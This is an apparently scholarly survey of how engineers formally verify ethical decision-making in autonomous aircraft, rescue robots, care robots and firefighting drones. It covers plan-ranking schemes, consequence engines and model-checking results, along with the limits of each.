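Let S1 and S2 be the sets of concerns that plans p1 and p2 risk violating. Plan p1 is more ethical than p2 if either of these conditions holds:

1. S2 contains a concern that ranks higher than every concern in S1.
2. At some rank i, S1 contains fewer concerns than S2, and every concern in S1 that ranks above i pairs off with one of the same rank in S2.

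If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical. (The first condition as printed compares S2 with itself, which is evidently a slip.) Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use the same kind of comparison for AI systems in general and express it more compactly. If V_i(p) is the number of concerns of rank i that plan p violates, then:

p1 is more ethical than p2  ⇔  V_k(p1) < V_k(p2), where k is the highest rank at which the two plans' numbers differ

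In the main example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three unsafe ones:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

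The road is better than the field with people because that field has a concern of rank 5 and the road has none above rank 4. The road and the field with power lines each have one concern of rank 4, so these cancel out. The field with power lines also has one concern of rank 3 and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road. The field with power lines comes second, even though it has twice as many violations as the field with people, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single graver one.

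The brake-failure case needs only the first condition. The aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail, with a manned aircraft crossing the runway ahead. The ranks are 1 for damaging itself, 2 for hitting airport hardware, 3 for hitting people and 4 for hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left because this risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights (1 and 2), while turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (1 and 3), and continuing risks hitting the manned aircraft (4).

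The exact definition matters because a natural paraphrase changes it. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, summarise Ethan as preferring plans that violate less serious concerns and, where the seriousness is equal, the plan with the fewest violations. Suppose one plan violates concerns of ranks 4 and 3, and another violates concerns of ranks 4, 2 and 1. A programmer who followed the summary literally might choose the first plan because it has two violations rather than three. Under the definition, the second plan is better, because the plans first differ at rank 3, where only the first has a violation.

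### Checking the agent's choices

The researchers verified the agent in a third case, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the agent turns right and the intruder keeps coming. The agent's ordinary plans would only make it turn right again, so it asks the planner, which offers three alternatives:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
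| Turn left | The turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same rank 4 risk plus others.

For the verification, the researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail. The model checker AJPF then explored every sequence of events that could follow. They checked four properties, one for each concern:

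- If the chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every untried plan.
- If it risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting either those or an aircraft.
- If it risks breaking the 500-foot rule, every untried plan risks breaking that rule or hitting something, on the ground or in the air.
- If it breaks the turn-right rule, every untried plan risks violating at least one of the four concerns.

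In symbols, the property about objects on the ground is:

□ ( B concern(ground) → B others_violate(ground, aircraft) )

As before, □ means "always" and B marks something the agent believes. AJPF explored 54 states for each property and took 21 to 25 seconds to confirm that it held.

Together, the properties guarantee that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried alternative violates one at least as grave. They do not show that the agent follows the whole plan order. Suppose a faulty agent made an emergency landing after the left turn failed, when it could have returned to base. All four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

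The test case is also too small to exercise all four properties. Only the emergency landing risks breaking the 500-foot rule or hitting objects on the ground. An agent that follows the plan order tries the landing last, when no untried plans are left, so the properties covering these two risks are trivially true. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and leave open how well it scales. They also dislike that they had to add beliefs to the program purely for verification, because these could affect what it does.

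Later work addressed the small test case. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports verifying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Slavkovik explain that the verifiers replaced the planner with a component that labelled plans at random, and the model checker then covered every combination of violated concerns. This is much stronger evidence than a check of three hand-written plans.

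The framework changed less, and Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper repeats the journal version's definitions. These define an ethical policy as a set of principles with an ordering that allows ties. Each principle covers what the agent allows to happen as well as what it causes. The policy also includes a principle that is always satisfied, so that violating any real principle counts as worse than violating none.

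Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, list another check, in which the verifiers kept the landing sites and their consequences fixed but varied which sites were available. After adding an empty field to the list, they confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2024 that this is closer to validation, because it tests whether people have chosen the right concerns and put them in the right order.

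Such checks are worthwhile because an agent can follow a mistaken policy perfectly. The conference paper's program listing for the brake failure contains an example, probably by accident. It numbers the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the plan order as defined, an agent with those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. A check that the agent turns left when it can would reveal the mistake, but a proof that it obeys its policy would not.

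### Small risks and large harms

The plan order ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. Suppose the aircraft can reach only two sites. One is a large field with a single walker at the far edge, and the aircraft has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the walker if it lands there. The other is an electricity substation, which the aircraft would certainly wreck, cutting off power to a town. The planner labels the field with a concern of rank 5 and the substation with one of rank 4, so the agent flies into the substation, although most people would choose the field.

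The order also fails to protect people in some cases where it should. If the agent must choose between the field with the walker and a field where a school is holding its sports day, it treats the two plans as equally ethical, because both risk hitting people and so have the same label. Drechsler and Plump's system reports such ties so that a human can decide or the designers can add another concern. That is better than hiding them, but a human may not have time to decide if the aircraft has only two minutes of fuel left.

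One fix is to split the concern by likelihood, so that a probable collision with people ranks above damage to infrastructure and an unlikely one ranks below it. The labels stay simple enough for model checking, but someone has to choose the threshold, and a tiny change in the estimated risk could reverse the decision. Splitting a concern can also change the number of violations. A plan that would hit a shed and a parked car has one violation if the policy lists property, but two if it lists buildings and vehicles separately. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher conceded that researchers lacked a good understanding of what should count as a single ethical feature, and of how far features need labels for severity and uncertainty.

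Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that the earlier ranking of plans assumes that actions have certain outcomes. Their method uses probabilities and considers whole sequences of actions. Adding up expected harm would make ten injuries exactly as bad as a death if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100. They instead adapt the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, in which the agent imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome gives reason for regret if another plan could have led to a better one and was already the better choice, given the probabilities, when the agent decided. The method chooses the plan with the lowest probability of regret.

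The test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving the two hours until his next delivery if he waits. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5. Since stealing has the higher expected value, Hal's death after waiting would be a reason for regret, but a death after stealing would not. An absolute rule against breaking the law favours waiting instead. The method lets the people responsible for the system rank one moral theory above another or treat them as equals.

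That choice also determines whether the aircraft would land in the walker's field or hit the substation. If harm to people ranks strictly above damage to infrastructure, the aircraft still wrecks the substation, because even a 1 in 100,000 difference in the danger to people overrides any objection about the power supply. If the two rank equally, the agent would have reason to regret hitting the substation in every outcome, but to regret landing in the field in only one outcome in 100,000, so it would choose the field. Probabilities are enough to distinguish the walker's field from the sports day, but getting the substation case right also requires people to give up the strict ranking.

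This is a drawback, because a strict ranking is easy to inspect. A regulator can read a ranked list of five concerns and disagree with it, and nobody has to state how many substations are worth a life. The simple order may be good enough for a handful of emergencies in which the options differ greatly. It is harder to defend for a machine that poses small risks to people all day, as a driverless car does.

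### Trusting the planner

Like the proof about the care robot, this one holds even if the agent's information is wrong, so the agent will land among people if the planner has labelled their field as safe. The planner can also miss a good option, such as a nearby empty field. The proof still holds in that case, because "the most ethical available plan" means the best of the plans that the planner returned.

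The journal version acknowledges this with the phrase "to the best of its beliefs". The researchers' usual defence, that people judge each other's decisions in the same way, is weaker here because the labels contain much of the ethical judgement. Someone has to decide whether an empty road is critical infrastructure, or whether a plan that passes 200 metres from a house "risks" hitting people, and the agent accepts the answer.

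Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose using separate components, which they call evidential reasoners, to each assess one feature of the options, such as safety or privacy, and an arbiter to make the ethical comparison. Engineers could then verify the arbiter by model checking and use other methods to establish how accurate each reasoner is. This would show which component was responsible for a wrong label, though it wouldn't make the labels correct. Dennis and Slavkovik regard obtaining the information needed for ethical reasoning as a key open area of research.

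### Two flight phases at once

Dennis and colleagues also assume that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. But if an intruder appears while the aircraft is landing, the aircraft is in two contexts at once. The landing policy might rank damaging the aircraft 1 and hitting the runway lights 2, while the collision-avoidance policy ranks damaging the aircraft 1 and breaking the turn-right rule 2. These ranks come from separate lists, so hitting the lights and breaking the rule aren't necessarily equally bad just because both are ranked 2. If one plan hits the lights and another breaks the rule, the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

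The researchers recognise this problem and say the plan order would need to be extended to handle it. For unfamiliar contexts, they suggest that a second agent could represent the place the aircraft is entering. The aircraft would send this agent its formal concerns, such as "do not harm people", and the agent would reply with a list of what would violate those concerns there. Both agents would need to interpret the concerns in the same way. The researchers left this idea for future work.

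In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues returned to the question with Juno, a system they tested in a simulated smart home. They note that Ethan takes the ranking for each context from an outside source, with no account of how that source produces it. In Juno, each context is a logical condition, such as "it is night", paired with changes to the system's default values. AJPF explored every combination and sequence of contexts and proved that the house always responds to a fire by attempting an evacuation.

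Juno avoids contradictions by requiring any two contexts that can occur together to agree on every value they both set. Conflicting contexts remain an unsolved problem. A similar requirement wouldn't help the landing aircraft, because its two policies already agree on the only concern they share. Someone would still have to decide before the flight whether hitting the runway lights is worse than turning the wrong way.

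## Verifying a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions

The aircraft's agent accepts the planner's labels rather than working out what each plan would do. A robot can instead predict the results of its actions by simulating them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the component that does this a consequence engine. As part of the robot's control system, the engine runs a simulator while the robot moves, using models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

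Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, compares a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions to a passer-by who sees someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement. To intervene, the passer-by has to be kind, but also able to predict where the other person will end up.

### The rule for a person walking towards a hole

Suppose a robot has four possible actions while a person nearby walks towards a hole. The engine simulates each action and scores the outcome for the robot and for the person: 0 if they are safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

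| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

A short if-then rule then selects an action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, which an ordinary safety rule would forbid. "Equally safe" also covers the case where the person will fall in whatever the robot does, so the robot then protects itself.

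Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They don't suggest that an ethicist would call a robot that follows the rule ethical.

### Experiments with two and three small robots

The researchers tested the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other e-pucks played the humans. They couldn't detect the hole, but they turned away from obstacles, so the robot could rescue one by getting in its way. A camera system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations at about 600 times real speed. It started a new set of simulations every half-second, which was enough time to simulate about 30 actions, each for 10 seconds ahead.

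The physical robot used a sum of weighted scores rather than the simple form of the if-then rule. The scores drew it towards its goal and, more strongly, towards any "human" in danger.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one endangered "human", it diverted that "human" in every run. The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, both starting at the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one "human" in about 58% and both in 9%. It saved neither in roughly 14 runs, sometimes because it dithered. Winfield explains that the engine could change its decision every half-second, so the robot could set off towards one "human", switch to the other and reach neither in time.

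The robot's successes in this trial depended a good deal on luck. The "humans" never started at exactly the same moment or place, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. A robot that picked one at random and stuck to its choice might well have done better. Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought the choice should be made on ethical grounds, not for engineering convenience.

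### Rewriting the engine for a model checker

These trials couldn't establish that the engine always picks the most ethical action. The original program was also hard to check, because it mixed ethical scoring with ordinary steering and was written in Python, while the model checker AJPF works on Java programs. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rewrote the engine as a separate program that AJPF could check.

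The new engine ranks human safety above the robot's. It first adds up each action's scores for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot. If several remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. In the example of the hole, the first step leaves only "ahead right".

The filter is slightly better than the original if-then rule. If two actions would both save the person but one would send the robot into the hole, the if-then rule accepts either action, while the filter rejects the one that would needlessly wreck the robot.

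A model checker needs a finite number of situations to explore, so the researchers replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid that has a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls in, because this is false. In some situations the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in before it got there. The researchers then added two facts for the model checker to track, whether a human is in danger and whether the robot has a safe path to them, and proved a weaker property for each human:

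□ ( B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1) → □ ¬ B in_hole(h1) )

In words, if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it can safely reach them, it never later believes that human 1 has fallen in.

The property holds for both humans because, on this grid, the robot never has to choose which of them to save. Whenever both humans move at once, the hole is between the robot and human 2, so the property doesn't require the robot to do anything for human 2. Dennis and colleagues recognise this as an artefact of their set-up. The proof therefore doesn't show how the robot would handle the dilemma it failed to handle in the arena, where it had to choose between the two.

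### Why human 2 usually falls

The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls in, but human 2 falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

The cause is the robot's first move. The engine can't detect that a human is in danger until that human has taken a step, so at the start it rates every move that avoids the hole as equally ethical. The robot then goes to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to human 2. Dennis and colleagues say that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, so what happened to the humans depended on a navigation rule that nobody had written with ethics in mind.

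These figures differ greatly from those for the physical robots. At least one human always stays out of the hole on the grid, compared with 58% of the time in the arena. Both stay out in about 28% of cases on the grid and 9% in the arena. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one step. The "humans" also behaved differently, since the e-pucks headed steadily for the hole while the simulated humans might pause. The probability of 0.71875 is exact for the grid but is not a usable estimate for the physical arena.

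### Checking the engine without a world

Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the engine in isolation. They gave it four abstract actions, and for each one a stand-in for the simulator could return any combination of four outcomes: a human falls in the hole, a human is in a collision, the robot falls in the hole, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored them all.

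They proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. If it selects an action that it predicts will send the robot into the hole, it predicts that every other action will put a human or the robot in the hole or involve a human in a collision. These and similar results for the other outcomes confirm that the engine follows the intended priorities, which rank even a collision involving a human as worse than the loss of the robot. The check covers every possible prediction, so it applies in a room as well as on a grid, provided that the predictions are right.

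Like the properties for the aircraft, these properties compare only the worst outcome of each action. An engine would still satisfy them if it chose an action that led to a human collision and a wrecked robot over one that led only to the collision.

The other gap is that each action in this check could involve at most one human fall and one human collision, whereas the engine adds up scores across all the humans present. With a score of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, an action that bumps into three people totals 12, so the engine would prefer to let one person fall into the hole, for a total of 10. Few people would agree with that choice, and the check could not have revealed it.

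### Asimov's laws as a test code

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) combined internal simulation with formal verification on NAO robots, which are small humanoids. It built on a design from Winfield and Vanderelst's *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, which used internal simulation without formal verification. That design reduced each option to a single number, which made its decisions hard to explain and check. The new version compares options by explicit rules, which the researchers wrote as a BDI agent in Python.

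The ethical layer is separate from the rest of the robot's program, and it receives each proposed task before the robot carries it out. A simulation module predicts the results, and a decision module compares them. If every proposed task would leave a human too close to danger, a planner adds three rescue tasks, each of which sends the robot to a different point on the human's predicted path. One is the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along. Arkin's governor, by contrast, can only veto what the rest of the system proposes. The layer also logs its predictions, beliefs and choices, which an accident investigator could use.

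The researchers needed some code of ethics to test, and they chose Asimov's three laws because these are simple and well known:

1. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

They don't recommend these laws for real robots. Among other faults, the laws don't specify what a robot should do when two humans are in danger and it can save only one.

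The decision module represents each law as a distance. It first compares how close each task would bring the human to danger, then how far it would leave the robot from the place it was ordered to go, and finally how close it would bring the robot to danger. A later comparison counts only if the earlier ones are tied. Each comparison has a threshold, so two tasks that both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger count as tied. Setting these thresholds is partly an ethical decision, because a different distance can change which law determines the robot's choice.

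### Five experiments with humanoid robots

One NAO robot ran the ethical layer and another played the human. Their arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a safe object and a dangerous one.

| Experiment | What the "human" does | The robot's goal or order | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | Its own goal is the dangerous object | Went to the safe object |
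| Obedience | Stands still | The "human" orders it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | Walks towards the dangerous object | Its own goal is the safe object | Intercepted the "human", then went to the safe object |
| Rescue despite an order | Walks towards the dangerous object | The "human" orders it to the dangerous object | Intercepted the "human", then obeyed |
| Rescue with extra rules | Walks towards the dangerous object | Its own goal is the safe object | Intercepted the "human" further along the path, then went to the safe object |

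The extra rules in the last experiment break ties. When the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers an interception point where it will have longer to wait. When the human is close, it prefers a shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

The extra waiting time helped compensate for errors in the simulator. In the first rescue, the simulator predicted the robots' walking times incorrectly, so the robot arrived from the side instead of meeting the "human" on its path. With time to spare, the robot met the "human" on the path.

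The robot did what the laws required in all five cases. But Bremner and colleagues describe only one run of each experiment, which they call representative of several, so the results show that the design can work but not how often it does. The "human" also walked at about 2 centimetres per second, half the robot's speed. A person typically walks at around 1.4 metres per second, and the ethical layer made a decision about once a second, so a real person could cross nearly all of the 1.5-metre safety margin between decisions.

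### Proofs for two tasks and for three

To verify the decision module, Bremner and colleagues wrote software that translates its Python rules into a model for AJPF. AJPF therefore checks a model of those rules and not the program on the robot. In place of the simulator, they supplied every possible result of every comparison. They then checked three properties of whichever task the robot chooses:

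- No alternative would keep the human safer.
- If an alternative would bring the robot closer to where it was ordered to go, that alternative would put the human in more danger.
- If an alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either put the human in more danger or take the robot further from where it was ordered to go.

Together, these properties capture the whole order of the three laws, whereas the 2015 properties did not fully capture the order of their priorities. The versions given here follow the paper's verbal descriptions because its printed formulas contain slips. The First Law formula swaps the two tasks, so a correct robot would fail it.

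| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the comparisons | States explored | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unfinished | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Consistent with one another | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" mainly means that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. Without this assumption, the three tasks can beat one another in a circle, leaving no best task. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot always chooses something, AJPF quickly found such a counterexample. With the assumption, AJPF completed the proof in about three days.

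The assumption is reasonable because real distances can't form such a circle, as a supplement to the paper argues informally. But the argument also requires that no two tasks ever have exactly the same distance or time. If the two best tasks tied on everything, the program would choose neither. Exact ties between measured distances are unlikely, and the researchers leave removing this requirement to future work.

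They consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. In the rescue experiments, however, the robot compared five: going to either object, or to any of the three interception points. Five tasks make ten pairs. Each pair has three possible results under each of the three laws, which gives 27 combinations for one pair. Ten pairs have about 200 trillion combinations, including inconsistent ones, which is far too many for AJPF to explore.

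The gap is probably harmless here. The program chooses a task only if it beats each of the others separately, and adding a fourth or fifth task doesn't change how any two compare. A short deductive proof could cover any number of tasks and would suit this program better than exhaustive search.

### Where the predictions go wrong

All these proofs take the simulator's predictions as given. The 2014 engine assumed that the "human" would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. The NAO's simulator assumed that the "human" was heading for whichever object was closest to its line of travel and didn't know which objects were dangerous. Rerunning the simulation every second or half-second corrects small errors, because the predictions improve as the robot gets closer.

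Repetition doesn't help if the assumption is wrong. If a technician walked over to switch off an overheating machine, the simulator would treat the technician as someone who hadn't noticed the danger, and the robot would stand in the way. It would stay there even if told to move, because the First Law overrides the Second. The program would still satisfy all three laws as the researchers verified them.

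Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't recognise when a harmless action will lead to a position from which every later action is bad. On the grid, for example, a first move to the corner hurts nobody but often leaves the robot unable to help human 2.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of consequence engines in *Mechanical Conscience* and propose judging a robot's whole course of behaviour. Their method adds up expected violations over a future period and adjusts the robot's actions to reduce the total. However, the basic version of their filter still considers only the current step. Considering a longer period requires predicting further ahead, which gives errors more time to grow. Adding up violations also lets many small ones outweigh a serious one, as with the three bumped pedestrians.

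The 2015 engine also ignores context, so it gives a collision the same score whether the robot bumps into a healthy adult or a frail patient. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be too simple for robots in people's homes, where a duty to report a problem can conflict with someone's privacy. The engine can't make exceptions to its order of priorities either. Because it always puts humans first, it can't let a robot come uncomfortably close to someone to avoid being destroyed, even though people might accept that.

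Someone could also change the rule after the proof. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, argue that building ethical robots inevitably makes it possible to build unethical ones. A robot that can predict what will harm a person needs only a small change to its logic to become competitive or aggressive. Winfield, in *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, concludes that this risk casts serious doubt on putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots.

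### Robots with learned predictors

Many newer robots predict consequences with a learned world model, a neural network trained to forecast the results of an action. Such a model can cover situations that nobody could program by hand. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' decisions, describes a small world model that flags likely failures when its forecasts become uncertain. In tests that included a two-armed robot handling cables, its detection rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the next-best learned method's. The model is useful as a warning system, but it cannot prove that the robot will act safely, and a failed grip on a cable is much easier to predict than harm to a person.

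Engineers can prove some safety properties of robots that use learned components. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a method that calculates a region containing every position a robot could reach while following a path planned by a neural network. If the region contains no obstacles, the robot can't hit one. The researchers demonstrated the method on a physical wheeled robot and applied it to a simulated quadcopter, where the calculation took one to two minutes. When the model of the robot's motion is itself learned, the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. The method proves physical safety but doesn't address which of two harms a robot should accept.

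The recent work closest to ethics offers weaker evidence. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) replaces the simulator with a language model that reads a task description and estimates the risk that the task is unethical. If the risk is too high, a simulated robot arm moves to a safe position. In testing, the model was right about 73% of the time and missed about a third of the unacceptable cases (419 of 1,285). Its errors on new examples also grew during training, a sign that it was memorising its training data.

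*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that robots should learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that engineers can analyse formally, and measure how much the two differ. This would address the weakest point in the work on consequence engines, where the proof covers only what happens after the simulator has made its prediction. The proposal is still mostly a research programme. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use, and expected none for some years.

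## Checking a robot's design against its rules

A proof about a robot's consequence engine does not cover the rest of the robot's software. A care robot with a faultless decision module could still reach a fallen person late because another part of its program was fetching pasta. Engineers can look for such faults by modelling all of the robot's high-level control software and checking the model against SLEEC rules such as ALMI's.

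### Drawing a design in RoboChart

The researchers who developed the SLEEC language draw these models in RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot software. *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software via RoboChart* (Li, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes its main parts. A robotic platform lists what the hardware offers, such as an event for detecting an obstacle and an operation for moving. State machines define how the robot uses these, and a controller connects the state machines to the platform. In the simplest example, a ground robot has two states, Moving and Turning. When it detects an obstacle, it resets a clock and enters Turning. Once the clock passes a set value, it returns to Moving.

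Many engineers sketch state machines to guide programmers. A RoboChart state machine diagram also has an exact mathematical meaning, because a program called RoboTool translates it into tock-CSP, the same language that is used to check rules against each other with software. Each possible execution of the design becomes a trace, which is a sequence of events and clock ticks (called tocks).

The rule also becomes a tock-CSP process, so the model checker FDR can compare it with the design. For example, R2 gives ALMI two minutes to call for help after a smoke alarm. If one tock stands for a minute, R2 allows the trace "SmokeDetectorAlarm, tock, CallEmergencySupport" but excludes "SmokeDetectorAlarm, tock, tock, tock", because the third tock arrives before any call. FDR ignores events that the rule doesn't mention and searches all the design's traces for one that the rule excludes. If there is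 none, the design conforms to the rule.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on whether a rule sets a deadline. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm if it starts its camera with a person nearby, and they give two versions of this rule, one with a two-second limit and one with no limit. Without a limit, the rule's process lets any amount of time pass, so a drone that starts its camera once and never sounds the alarm still conforms. With the limit, the same drone breaks the rule at the third one-second tock.

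Engineers can check RoboChart models for other properties, but according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), they need a good knowledge of CSP to state the more complex ones. They don't need it to write SLEEC rules, because software translates the rules into CSP.

### What the robot knows and how it finds out

R3, the rule about a person on the floor, depends on whether the person agrees to a call, but it doesn't specify how or when the robot should find out.

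An ordinary comparison of traces can't handle this because it treats reading a measure as an event like any other. The process for R3 reads humanAssents immediately after the fall, so a design would match only if it took the same reading at the same moment. A robot that took it a little later would fail for no ethical reason. Calinescu and colleagues explain that standard notions of conformance can't distinguish the capabilities a robot uses for its mission from those it needs to perceive its surroundings. For example, a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't require the robot to carry a thermometer if it can get the temperature another way.

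Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore treat a measure as a question that the robot can always answer at once. Rules restrict events, and measures only supply the information that determines which restriction applies. On their definition, a design conforms to a rule if, for every trace t of the design, the rule allows some trace t′ that meets two conditions:

1. t and t′ contain the same events from the rule, in the same order and at the same times.
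2. At each of these events, t and t′ record the same values for the rule's measures.

(Read literally, the printed definition strips out the tocks along with everything else that isn't one of the rule's events, which would make deadlines meaningless. The explanation beside it makes clear that timing counts.)

A conforming design may read its measures in any order, read others that the rule doesn't mention, and continue unrelated work. The second condition stops FDR from passing a robot that ignores a person who wants help. Without it, FDR could match that robot's silence with the silence that R3 requires after a refusal.

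### A fall while the robot is fetching ingredients

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI whose engineers had inadvertently given priority to finishing the current task. When they check it against R3, the tool returns a counterexample. In the trace, one tock stands for about a minute:

| Minutes since the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | It is mealtime, the user isn't occupied, and the robot tells them about the meal |
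| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects a person on the floor |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The person assents, and the robot calls emergency support |

Five tocks pass between the fall and the call, and R3 allows four. If the person had refused, R3 would have banned a call for the first four minutes, and the same slow robot would not have broken any rule.

The trace shows that the robot spent three minutes on the ingredients and that another two passed before it made the call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the team must revise the design so that abandoning a non-critical task doesn't delay the response to a fall. In RoboChart, the engineers could add a transition that leaves the fetching state as soon as the robot detects the fall, then run the check again. They shouldn't stop at the first design that passes, because saving a single minute would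 satisfy R3 but still leave the person on the floor for four minutes before the robot called anyone.

### A firefighting drone and a dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the method on two robot designs that they adapted from published research. One is a drone that looks for fires at a warehouse, films them for a human operator and sprays water. The other robot helps a physically impaired person put on a coat or gown, watches for falls and opens the curtains. Specialists in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote most of the rules, and the researchers added some of their own.

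| Robot | Rules at first | Rules after removing conflicts and redundancy | Rules checked against the design | Rules violated | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 14 seconds |
| Dressing robot | 21 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 863 seconds for four rules |

The method found a violation in each design, but it covered only 7 of the 25 remaining rules. The researchers had encouraged the specialists to imagine robots with extra abilities, so some rules involved events that weren't in the designs and couldn't be checked. The results show that the method can find faults, but they give little indication of how well a finished robot would comply with a full set of rules.

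Under one rule, the drone must go home when its battery is critical, unless someone is nearby and the temperature is very high, in which case it must sound the alarm. The design sent the drone home in both cases because it didn't check again for people at that point. The researchers concluded that the design had to change.

The dressing robot's violation is harder to judge. If the user abandons dressing, Rule4 gives them two minutes to agree to try again. If they don't, the robot must call support, provided the user assents. Separately, the design makes the robot call support within one minute if the user falls and assents to a call. In the counterexample, the user falls, assents, and then abandons dressing. The design requires a call within the minute, but Rule4 forbids one until the two minutes are up.

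Most people reading Rule4 wouldn't notice that ban. It comes from the translation into tock-CSP, where the rule's process accepts only an agreement to retry during those two minutes. An early call is therefore a violation, even when it is about a fall. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, and the proposed repair was to relax it. But Rule3, as printed, also requires a call within one minute of a fall if the user assents and there is no emergency, so a design that calls later could satisfy Rule4 but break Rule3. It would probably be better to rewrite Rule4 so that it doesn't apply to someone who has fallen.

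The design passed Rule3, but a design that called nobody in an emergency would pass it too. The rule ends "unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency", which is meant to let the robot call without assent in an emergency. But the last defeater takes priority and specifies no alternative response, so an emergency disables the whole rule.

### The toolkit and its limits

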